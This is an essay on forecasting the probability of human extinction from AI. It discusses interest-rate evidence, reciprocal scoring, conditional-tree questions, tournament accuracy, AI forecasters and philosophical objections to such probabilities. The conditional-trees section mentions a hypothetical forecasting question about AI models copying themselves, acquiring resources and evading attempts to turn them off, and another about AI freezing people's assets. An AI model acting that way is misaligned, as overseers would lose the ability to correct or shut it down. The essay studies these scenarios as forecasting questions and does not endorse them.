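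Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, models an economy of people in different circumstances in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In his main scenario, AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero. If AI enriches people who own risky assets while others expect to consume less, the others may want to hold more safe bonds, which would push the safe rate down. This could mask the upward pressure that a widespread fear of extinction would put on rates.

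*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026) examined how interest rates on US government bonds changed around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. The rates fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI to arrive sooner.

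In a simple version of their model, the average release corresponds to a fall of 0.098 percentage points in the yearly probability of an "extreme outcome". This could be either extinction or such abundance that nobody needs money, since a bond is worthless in both cases. It is hard to believe that investors became less worried about extinction with every new AI model. If the effects of all 30 releases lasted and added up, the yearly probability would have fallen by about 2.9 points, so investors would have had to start from a yearly probability of at least 2.9%, which is about 25% over a decade.

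Andrews and Farboodi don't choose between this explanation and others, such as slower expected growth in consumption. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* suggests another, that good news about AI makes government debt look safer, so investors accept a lower return on it.

Stock prices are even less useful here. Andrews and Farboodi show that the price of one asset relative to another that pays out on the same date doesn't depend on the probability of extinction, because extinction makes both worthless. Only a comparison between money now and money later can reveal that probability.

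### Predicting other forecasters

Forecasters can also receive a reward now for matching someone else's forecast. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing people with strong records into two separate groups, asking each person to predict the other group's median, and giving larger rewards for closer predictions. If everyone expects the other group to study the question carefully and report its best guess, they can best predict that guess by doing the same. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 used this method for its long-run questions.

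Rewarding forecasters for agreeing doesn't guarantee that they will try to find the truth. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize if all three agree. Each could answer zero without any work, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modelling, and any of these answers wins if all three give it. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, and that it leads everyone to the same answer, they must do it as well to win the prize.

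In June 2021 Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions that would soon have answers, such as COVID cases, the weather and oil prices at the end of the month. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group competed for prizes under Brier scoring, another competed to match a panel of superforecasters, and the third was entered in a random draw for the same prizes. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate and both beat the third. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of outcomes each person considered possible, the Brier group did slightly better than the matching group.

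*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) notes that this wasn't quite reciprocal scoring, because people predicted a separate expert panel rather than each other. In a second study, two teams of skilled forecasters did predict each other's estimates of how 13 policies, or bundles of policies, would affect COVID deaths. But nobody could observe what would have happened under each policy, so the study mainly showed how the method works in practice.

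Extinction is a harder case because the two groups may share a mistake. Suppose a forecaster believes the risk is 30% but expects the other group's median to be 1%. The forecaster would then expect a penalty of 0.29², or about 0.08, for reporting 30% and none for reporting 1%. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem but reply that people with strong records are unlikely to be biased. Those records are on short-run questions, however, and the sceptics and the concerned experts disagree about whether the skill carries over to extinction.

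Private knowledge creates a similar difficulty. A forecaster who has found an important but obscure article should ignore it if the other group hasn't read it. The proposed solution is to use large groups that share information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This wouldn't work for unpublished results that only a few people inside an AI company have seen.

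In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest using the same approach to reward good explanations and useful questions as well as probabilities. They think it could save many lives even if it improves forecasts only one to five years ahead.

### Questions with earlier answers

**Conditional trees** are a method for finding near-term events that should change someone's estimate of the probability of extinction. For *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. They asked each for the probability that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 by 2100, then for earlier events that would raise or lower that probability. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the result. Eight superforecasters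 then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their own estimate of the risk.

The researchers ranked the questions by **value of information**, which measures how much the answer would change a person's estimate on average. A shocking event scores low if the person considers it nearly impossible. Ezra Karger gives an example on 80,000 Hours, from the institute's project with AI sceptics and concerned experts. The sceptics would raise their estimate of the risk from about 0.1% to 1% if independent evaluators found that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade attempts to turn them off. But they gave this only about a 1% chance of happening by 2030. Their estimate if it doesn't happen should be about 0.091%, because the two possibilities have to average out to what they believe now:

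0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0.091% ≈ 0.1%

They therefore expected, with 99% confidence, to learn almost nothing from the answer.

The highest-ranked question in the 2024 study was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale by 2050 and the response would be ineffective. Learning the answer would resolve, on average, 6.3% of the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction. The second-ranked question, at 3.6%, was whether AI systems would take away basic freedoms from many people by 2030, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. The best of the popular questions from existing forecasting sites would resolve only 0.28%. Among questions that would have answers by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the forecasting sites.

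The ninefold difference is small in absolute terms, and even the best question would leave about 94% of the uncertainty in place. The ratings also came from only eight people, who gave some of their answers in under a minute. McCaslin and colleagues found signs that superforecasters cared most about concrete harms, while experts also learned a lot from questions about whether researchers had succeeded in aligning AI. An event may therefore change one group's estimates but not the other's.

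From 2030, researchers can check whether forecasters change their estimates as they said they would. Someone who promised to triple their estimate after a particular disaster, but doesn't, will have to explain why. But a forecaster could keep every such promise and still have the wrong probability of extinction, since nobody can check whether the disaster made extinction three times as likely.

### Replaying a game

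Forecasts of extinction are hard to test because history happens only once. The Forecasting Research Institute is addressing this with *Freeciv*, a free clone of the strategy game *Civilization*, in which players develop rival societies over thousands of years. According to Alexander, the researchers can replay the game from a saved position as many times as they like and observe the whole distribution of outcomes.

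Researchers who can replay a game many times from the same position can compare a forecast probability with a frequency instead of with a single yes or no. If a society collapses in 130 of 1,000 replays, a forecaster who said 13% was right and one who said 1% was wrong. In any one game, though, the society would probably have survived, and the second forecaster would have had the better Brier score. The researchers are outside the game, so they are always there to record a collapse.

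The institute mainly wants to know whether AI forecasters can handle conditional questions and causal ones, which ask what difference one event makes to another. The two kinds of question can have opposite answers. For example, governments might agree to a strict AI treaty only after a frightening series of accidents, so extinction could be more likely in worlds with a treaty even if the treaty itself reduces the risk. Researchers can't rerun the real world without the treaty, but in *Freeciv* they can load an earlier position, change only one thing and see what follows.

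When the institute tested AI models around late 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Alexander accepts that the real world is harder to forecast than a game, but he sees no obvious reason why the gap between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasting should be different in a game. That is a reasonable basis for early experiments on those skills, but a weaker one for trusting a good *Freeciv* forecaster on extinction, because the game's rules stay the same in every replay and the forecaster can learn them from earlier games.

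## Does accuracy on near-term questions show whom to believe?

In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate of extinction from AI was about an eighth of the AI experts'. If their skill at short-run questions, such as who will win an election, carries over to extinction, the lower estimate deserves more trust. To test this, the organisers included questions that would have answers within a few years alongside those about 2100.

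### The tournament's first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises its September 2025 report on those questions. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and the small differences between groups could easily have been due to chance. Educated members of the public did much worse. Their typical score would have beaten only about 3% of the participants.

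Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave in 2022 to results that AI systems went on to achieve.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

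The experts did better in every row, though they gave the Olympiad result only an 8.6% chance. That result alone favours them by 8.6 ÷ 2.3, or 3.7 to 1. Multiplying the ratios from all four rows gives about 65 to 1, but that treats the results as independent. They probably mostly reflect one surprise, that language models improved much faster than people expected, so the evidence for the experts is considerably weaker than 65 to 1.

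The superforecasters came closer on climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had forecast 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000. In all these examples the superforecasters expected less change than the experts did, which made them more accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture but less accurate on AI.

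Individual forecasters did not beat a simple algorithm that predicted no change, or another that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but even it didn't beat the algorithm that extended the trend.

The institute then compared each participant's short-run accuracy with their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, meaning that the most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the least accurate ones. The tournament's accuracy scores therefore give no reason to prefer either side's extinction estimate.

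This is a fairly weak test. A score on 38 questions depends partly on luck, which could hide a modest relationship. The scores also covered bioweapons and renewable energy, so someone could have been excellent on AI and mediocre overall. A better test would be to ask the people who were right about AI what they think about extinction. The institute hopes to do something similar with its current panel, according to its post *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

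### Forecasts of AI progress since 2025

Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts with what happened over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public did worst. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, while the leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Someone who expected the leaders' six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

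Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person three hours. AI reached that level in April.

Todd isn't a neutral judge, since he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and he chose which forecasts to discuss. But he also criticises his own forecasting. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It scored 94% by September 2026. He thinks he was wrong partly because he expected progress to slow towards its pre-2024 pace. He also misread the early scores. A rise from 2% to 4% was as big a step on the curve that progress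 was following as a rise from 10% to 20%, but he treated it more like a rise from 10% to 12%.

People who follow AI for a living make the same mistake over much shorter periods. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* reviews predictions that its author made in mid-January for all of 2026. By early March, her forecast for the length of software tasks that AI could handle already looked clearly too conservative.

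The biggest misses were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved problem like those on the Millennium Prize list, seven famous problems that each carried a $1 million prize. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd gave a 7% chance that it would happen by the end of 2027. Alexander reports that as late as the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year.

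AI solved a Millennium Prize problem on September 8. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, found by an internal AI system, that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. OpenAI also released a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. On November 20 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Eliezer Yudkowsky notes, in a post quoted in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), that a week earlier forecasters had still expected this proof in 2035.

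The Brier penalty for the 5% forecast is 0.95², or about 0.90, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. A single miss like this proves little, because events with a 5% probability should happen one time in twenty. Even a long list of misses may be weaker evidence than it seems, since one wrong belief about the speed of AI progress would distort every forecast that depended on it. Alexander notes that some experts don't think there is a problem to explain.

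But forecasters who see that they underestimated progress one year can adjust the next. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment in which Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both badly underestimated progress at first. By the second year the experts had improved, while the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. This suggests that the superforecasters had a persistent bias on AI rather than one unlucky year.

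Forecasts about the economy were much more accurate. Most people expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that it hasn't. In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the forecaster compares AI to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly, because a new technology has to gain acceptance city by city and regulator by regulator. Someone can therefore be badly wrong about what AI will be able to do but right about how soon it will change ordinary life.

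### AI systems as forecasters

While forecasters were underestimating AI, AI was catching up with them at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test in which AI systems forecast events that haven't happened yet. Half of the questions come from data series such as share prices, and the rest come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In October 2025 superforecasters still led, with a Brier score of 0.081 compared with 0.101 for the best model (lower is better), as Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?*

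By July 2026 several systems had caught up, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best of them, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before. Parity means that the institute couldn't statistically distinguish the systems' accuracy from the superforecasters', which doesn't prove that they are equally accurate. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%.

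The comparison also relies on the superforecasters' 2024 forecasts, which were on different questions and are statistically adjusted for difficulty. The institute acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round for the autumn. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although superforecasters do best in teams that discuss and revise them. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but its objection about teams is fair.

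AI systems may do well by copying market prices. On market questions they could see the current price, and the forecasts of one earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. In *The Copier Line* (2026), Dominus found that none of 527 entrants had reliably beaten the price, after allowing for the number of entrants, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close. Forecasters can be accurate about elections by staying near a good market price, but no good market price exists for extinction.

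Results from live contests are mixed. Metaculus has repeatedly matched a team of its professional forecasters against a team of the best AI systems. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the professionals won all four of the quarterly contests it covers, and *FutureEval Spring Results* shows them ahead again in spring 2026. In the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament, AI systems held five of the top ten places on August 20, including first. By November, Alexander considered AI systems at least as good as the best humans on ordinary questions.

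In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who now works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, explains why he stopped dismissing AI forecasters. An AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For a question about Ethiopia, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the election board's files. De Neufville had thought that forecasting depended on judgement gained from living in the world, but he now suspects that people often use judgement because they don't have time to work out the base rates. Faster research is less of an advantage for questions about extinction, where more research won't turn up a base rate that everyone accepts.

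AI forecasters also have two weaknesses that matter here. In late 2025, the institute found that they were weak on conditional questions. Experts told Alexander that they expect gradual improvement and that the models are probably still behind top superforecasters. AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress, as has everyone else.

People also underestimated how quickly AI would improve at forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes forecasts from February 2026 of when AI would beat the superforecasters' score. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. AI drew level about five months later. The superforecasters came closest of the three groups, so they don't always do worse than experts on AI. The institute's trend line, drawn in October 2025, came closer still, projecting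 parity in November 2026.

### From elections to extinction

The case for trusting good short-run forecasters about extinction is that some of their skills are general. They keep their probabilities consistent, look for comparable cases and don't overreact to news. Good Judgment gives the example of Silicon Valley Bank's collapse in 2023, when traders suddenly bet that the US central bank would stop raising interest rates. The superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and they were right. Someone who is reliably sensible about banks and elections is probably more sensible than average about AI too. The tournament's participants did so much better than the educated public that forecasting skill must be real.

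But most of the dispute is between superforecasters and experts, and the evidence that superforecasters are more accurate than experts is weaker than their reputation suggests. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* found surprisingly few studies, and in the best of them forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. It also corrects the popular claim that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts, since part of that advantage came from a better method of combining the forecasts.

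Good forecasters also disagree with one another. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, points out that his forecasting group, Samotsvety, expected AI to transform the world more than the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did. An organisation that asks skilled forecasters about AI can get quite different answers depending on whom it invites.

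A more serious problem is that short-run questions reward people for expecting little change, even when they take this too far. Suppose that dramatic changes happen on 10% of a set of questions. Someone who gives each change a probability of r has an expected Brier penalty of

0.1 × (1 − r)² + 0.9 × r²

which is 0.096 if they say 2% and 0.100 if they say 20%. The first forecaster is too low by a factor of five and the second is too high by a factor of two, yet the first gets the better score. For most purposes this hardly matters. For extinction, a factor of five is a large part of what people are arguing about.

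Accuracy is even harder to judge when the events are rare. The median estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. Suppose a tournament had 38 independent questions about disasters, each with a 3% chance of happening. There is about a 31% chance (0.97³⁸) that none would happen, in which case a forecaster who said 0.38% every time would beat one who correctly said 3%. A record on 38 ordinary questions is even weaker evidence of which group's extinction estimate is closer to the truth.

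A calm temperament keeps forecasters from overreacting to news such as a bank failure, but it could also explain why superforecasters kept expecting AI progress to slow down. It helps if the world continues to behave as it usually does, and the two sides disagree about whether AI will change that.

Forecasters also can't practise on questions about 2100, because they get no early feedback. The machine learning researchers in Steinhardt's experiment could see within a year that their forecasts had been too low, and they improved. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends tracking accuracy on nearer questions but calls extending this to distant ones an open problem.

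An example in Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* shows how hard it is to judge a long-range forecast before its date arrives. He asked two AI forecasters for the chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040, and they gave 7% and 8.8%. A human superforecaster said 5–10%. The forecasts agree closely, but all three could be wrong, and nobody will know until 2040. The first AI called the goal an extraordinarily high bar "without transformative AI acceleration", so it may have given little weight to the possibility that AI would transform medicine before then.

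He also asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with computerised checks on data centres. The answers were 1% and 2.2%. Alexander, who wants such a treaty, decided that the question was probably too unlike the ones these systems are good at, and admitted that it looked bad to reject them the first time they challenged his worldview. His reason is a good one, but it would apply equally if an AI forecaster gave a high chance of a treaty or of extinction.

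People who correctly predicted rapid AI progress deserve some credit when they forecast extinction, because most of them named rapid progress as one reason AI would be dangerous. But a correct forecast of what AI can do doesn't settle whether it will kill anyone. Even a correct forecast that AI would solve the Riemann hypothesis, for example, wouldn't show whether a superintelligence would try to kill people. Suppose a sceptic gives superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 2% chance of killing everyone if it does, for a total of 0.4%. A worried expert gives 80% and 40%, for a total of 32%. If AI progress persuades the sceptic to accept the expert's 80%, the sceptic's total rises to 1.6%, and the expert's is still 20 times higher.

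The AI models behind the Automated AI Risk Outlook show a similar pattern on a smaller scale. The Forecasting Research Institute cites their strong results on ForecastBench as a reason to take their risk forecasts seriously. When each model assumed that AI would improve faster over the next six months than it had rated as likely, its probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4. That would raise the published figure from 0.47% to about 0.67%. Underestimating AI progress over a few months therefore can't explain much of the gap between these models' forecasts and those of someone like Evan Hubinger.

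More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by nine to one on how soon AGI would arrive, but both groups could still hold their 2022 views about what it would do after that.

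## Is there a distribution to be known at all?

Superforecasters and AI experts disagree about the probability of extinction, but both groups are willing to estimate it. Some critics think nobody has grounds to do so, however good their record on other questions. Economists and philosophers had much the same argument about business and war a century ago.

### Uncertainty without numbers

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished three kinds of probability judgement. A gambler can work out the odds for a die from its symmetry. A fire insurer can't do that for a house, but can count how many similar houses have burned down. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can do neither, because no group of past decisions is similar enough to be worth counting. Knight called measurable uncertainty "risk" and kept "uncertainty" for the rest. Economists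 now speak of **Knightian uncertainty** when they think no single probability is justified.

Knight thought the manufacturer could still form an estimate. Business people also judge how far to trust their estimates, and he thought this trust affects what they do as much as the estimates themselves. He also held that nothing is absolutely unique, so the house and the factory differ only in degree. By that standard, estimating the chance of extinction from AI is an extreme case of a difficulty people ordinarily face.

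John Maynard Keynes went further in *A Treatise on Probability*, also published in 1921. He argued that many probabilities have no numerical value and that people can't always say which of two is greater (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Historical appendix*). He gave the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the barometer is high but the clouds are black. He thought rain might then be neither more likely, less likely, nor exactly as likely as no rain.

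Keynes also discussed two English court cases. In one, a breeder sued a stallion's owner for selling the horse abroad before it could serve the breeder's mare. The judge thought the lost profit depended on too many contingencies, such as whether the foal would be born healthy, and awarded one shilling. In the other, a woman had reached the last 50 of a newspaper beauty contest, 12 of whom would win, but missed the final selection through the organiser's fault. The defence argued that nobody could calculate her chance, since it depended on one man's taste. The appeal court disagreed, noted that the average chance was about one in four, and let the jury's award of £100 stand. Keynes called the result rough justice and pointed out that 12/50 ignores relevant evidence, including that she had won the vote in her own district.

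Sixteen years later, in *The General Theory of Employment*, Keynes (1937) contrasted roulette with matters such as the prospect of a European war or the date at which a new invention becomes obsolete. About the latter, he wrote, "We simply do not know." But he conceded that people still have to act, and therefore behave as if they had multiplied every prospect by its probability.

The mathematician Frank Ramsey (1922), in *Mr Keynes on Probability*, thought Keynes had confused a probability that has no value with one that nobody is clever enough to work out. He compared Keynes to a surveyor who comes to a mountain hidden in mist and declares that its height isn't a number. Ramsey did accept that some questions have no answer, such as what probability the fact that Napoleon was a great general gives to the claim that Ramsey's carpet is blue.

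Experiments on how AI models misbehave clearly have some bearing on whether AI will cause human extinction. It is less clear that a mixed body of evidence supports a conclusion to some exact degree before anyone has judged it, in the way that a mountain has a height before anyone surveys it.

### Ideas nobody has had yet

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a different reason for scepticism in 1957. He argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends heavily on future knowledge, which nobody can predict scientifically. Anyone who could predict a discovery in full would already have made it. The physicist David Deutsch, who has developed Popper's ideas, applied the argument to technology in 2011. He pointed out that people in 1900 hadn't thought of nuclear power or the internet at all, so they didn't consider them unlikely.

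This argument threatens the forecaster's sample space. A list of AI outcomes that someone writes in 2026 probably omits important ones, including safety methods nobody has invented and dangers nobody has imagined. The usual remedy is to add an entry for "something else", but then the forecaster has to say how dangerous that is. Suppose someone gives 70% to the scenarios they can describe, in which they put the risk of extinction at 5%, and 30% to something else. If the risk under "something else" could be anything from 0% to 100%, the total lies between

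0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 0% = 3.5% and 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 100% = 33.5%

The forecaster knows nothing that narrows that range. The unknown discoveries could save people as easily as kill them, so Popper's argument counts equally against someone who is sure that humanity will survive.

The objection is weaker against forecasts that a discovery will be made than against forecasts of its content. Nobody in 2024 could have written down the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge and Claude found in November 2026, but forecasters could give a probability that AI would find one by a certain date. They expected it about nine years too late, which suggests that such forecasts are possible but can be poor.

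Followers of Popper think people can make decisions without probabilities. Masrani's *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* recommends proposing courses of action, criticising them as hard as the importance of the decision warrants, and choosing whichever survives best. This is sensible advice, and committees already do something like it. But one obvious criticism of an expensive precaution is that the danger is too unlikely to justify it, and answering that requires some idea of how likely the danger is.

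### What would justify a number

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case against using p(doom) in government. They write that if they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, readers would ask for their evidence. They know of only three ways to convince a sceptic that a probability is right, and argue that each fails for extinction from AI.

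Forecasters can base an estimate on a set of similar past cases, called a reference class, as car insurers do. Choosing a different set of past accidents might change an insurer's estimate by about 20%, but the reference classes people have tried for AI give wildly different estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor add that animal extinctions and industrial revolutions contain no information about whether people will build superintelligence or whether they will lose control of it, which are the two main unknowns.

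A tested theory can replace past cases as the basis for a probability estimate. Sherlock Holmes put the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds because he had worked out that the man was looking for a jewel hidden in one of six plaster busts. The best real example is asteroid impacts. Astronomers have counted thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, and physicists can estimate how much dust would darken the sky. No comparable theory exists for technological progress or for how governments will respond to it.

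Forecasters who have neither can ask people to trust their judgement because of their record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that accuracy about elections is little evidence of accuracy about aliens or AI, and that a tendency to exaggerate rare dangers is "simply empirically undetectable" from a record. They imagine a perfect forecaster and another who differs only in never giving a probability below 1%. Under one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show from their total scores that the first is better. Under the Brier score, it would take about a trillion.

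That conclusion is too strong. Their calculation compares total scores on two different sets of questions, most of them about fairly likely events. The error is much easier to detect by looking only at the forecasts of 1%. If the second forecaster gives 1% to 300 independent events whose true chance is one in a million, almost certainly none will happen. If 1% were right, there would be a 95% chance of at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). A few hundred questions would therefore be enough to show that 1% is too high, although it would take about 30,000 to show the same for a forecast of one in 10,000. Their other objection still stands, since a good record on 300 rare events of other kinds might not carry over to superintelligence.

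Two writers restated parts of this case after Evan Hubinger's post in September 2026. Gold compares AI with COVID, for which epidemiologists had earlier outbreaks, whole populations to study and well-tested biology. He accepts that subjective probabilities help people compare and revise their beliefs, but calls it "wildly irresponsible" to publish such an alarming estimate without that kind of evidence. He asks researchers to give their warnings in words.

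Harford doubts that even an accurate number would help much. He tells of a computer company whose planners forecast world demand for computing power. Their forecast may have been accurate, but they hadn't asked whether people would want that power in mainframes, which the company sold, or in laptops and games consoles. Similarly, an official who knew that the risk of extinction was 10% would still not know what to guard against.

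Guesses about the probability of extinction can also be further from the truth than most guesses. titotal compares them with guessing the population of Tanzania, which even people who have never looked it up know is between ten thousand and a billion. The probability of extinction has no similar lower limit above zero, so a guess of 1% could be too high by a factor of a hundred or of a billion.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments restricting people's freedom on the basis of probabilities that nobody can justify to the people affected, so they put the burden of proof on those with high estimates. Their admirers tend to forget that they don't object in principle to probabilities for unique events, or to companies using them privately. Their placement of the burden of proof is a reasonable political principle, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low, because if no forecasting method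 works, an estimate of 0.01% is unsupported too.

They also write that restricting AI development is "likely to increase x-risk", meaning existential risk. One reader asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. They could cite Keynes, who thought people can sometimes tell that one probability is greater than another without measuring either. But a judgement about which policy is more dangerous also needs support from past cases, a theory or a good record.

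### The argument from betting

The Bayesian answer begins by defining a credence by the bets a person would accept, an idea that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) traces to Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti.

Defining credences this way shows why they should obey the rules of probability. Suppose someone would pay 30 cents for a ticket worth $1 if people land on Mars before 2050, and 80 cents for a ticket worth $1 if they don't. A bookmaker who sells this person both tickets collects $1.10 and pays out $1 whatever happens. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a **Dutch book**, and people can avoid one here only if their prices for the two tickets add up to $1. But prices of 1 cent and 99 cents meet that condition, as do 60 cents and 40 cents, so the argument can't be used to work out the chance of a Mars landing.

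Some economists conclude that Knight's distinction is empty, because everyone who acts must have a probability. Mises Wire quotes Milton Friedman rejecting the distinction on the grounds that we may treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities" to events. This argument has some merit, because a government that does nothing about AI is also taking a gamble, even if it says it has no estimate.

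A single choice reveals very little, though. Someone who takes an umbrella thinks rain is likely enough to justify carrying it, which could mean 30% or 95%. Several choices together may not fit any probability. Daniel Ellsberg devised an experiment in which an urn holds 90 marbles, 30 red and 60 either blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests they think blue is less likely than red. The same people would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think blue is more likely than red. They seem to be avoiding the bets whose odds they don't know. A strict Bayesian can call this a mistake, or suggest that they suspect the person offering the bets of rigging the urn. Either way, Friedman's "as if" doesn't describe them.

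### Probabilities without frequencies

Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* relies less on betting. He argues first that numbers are clearer than words. "Very unlikely" could describe both people reaching Pluto by 2050 and people reaching another galaxy, though the second is far less likely. Percentages offer a hundred grades of likelihood instead of four or five.

Narayanan and Kapoor unintentionally illustrate his point. When the American regulator Lina Khan called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, they objected that this was about a thousand times too high to count as optimism. That puts their threshold at about 0.015%, which would have been hard to convey in words. Gold's proposal loses this kind of precision, because "AI could kill everyone" is compatible with a risk of one in a million. Hubinger's number at least excluded that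 possibility.

Critics often say that people who give a number are claiming knowledge they lack. Alexander replies that 50% describes how likely the outcomes are relative to each other, not how much evidence there is. He would give heads a 50% probability for a fair coin, for a coin that may be biased either way, and for an unknown process whose results someone has divided into "heads" and "tails" without saying which is which. People who want to know how much evidence supports an estimate can ask.

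He then says that someone who knew nothing about whether AI can destroy the world should also say 50%, and that people find this absurd because they know quite a lot, such as that most technologies haven't destroyed the world. The podcast episode *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability* criticizes this use of 50%, and Alexander's third coin shows what is wrong with it. The answer for that coin is 50% because somebody hid which result is called heads, so swapping the labels would make no difference. Nobody has shuffled the labels "extinction" and "survival", so that symmetry is missing, and answering 50% repeats the lottery player's reasoning.

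Alexander's best argument is that probabilities from the forecasting group Samotsvety are useful, whatever we call them. When the group gives a 17% chance that a president will be impeached, it has a record of being right about 17% of the time at that level of confidence. The group also revises the number sensibly as news comes in, and an oil trader who relied on it would do better than one who picked a number at random. If someone insists that this still isn't a real probability, Alexander offers to call it a "shmrobability" and keep using it. He puts the chance that AI destroys all humans before 2100 at 20%.

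This works very well for the 17%. But people have observed the useful properties only in forecasts of things like impeachments, and calling the 20% a probability too doesn't give it those properties. Alexander accepts that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about politics, but he thinks a number is still the best way to express a lightly held opinion.

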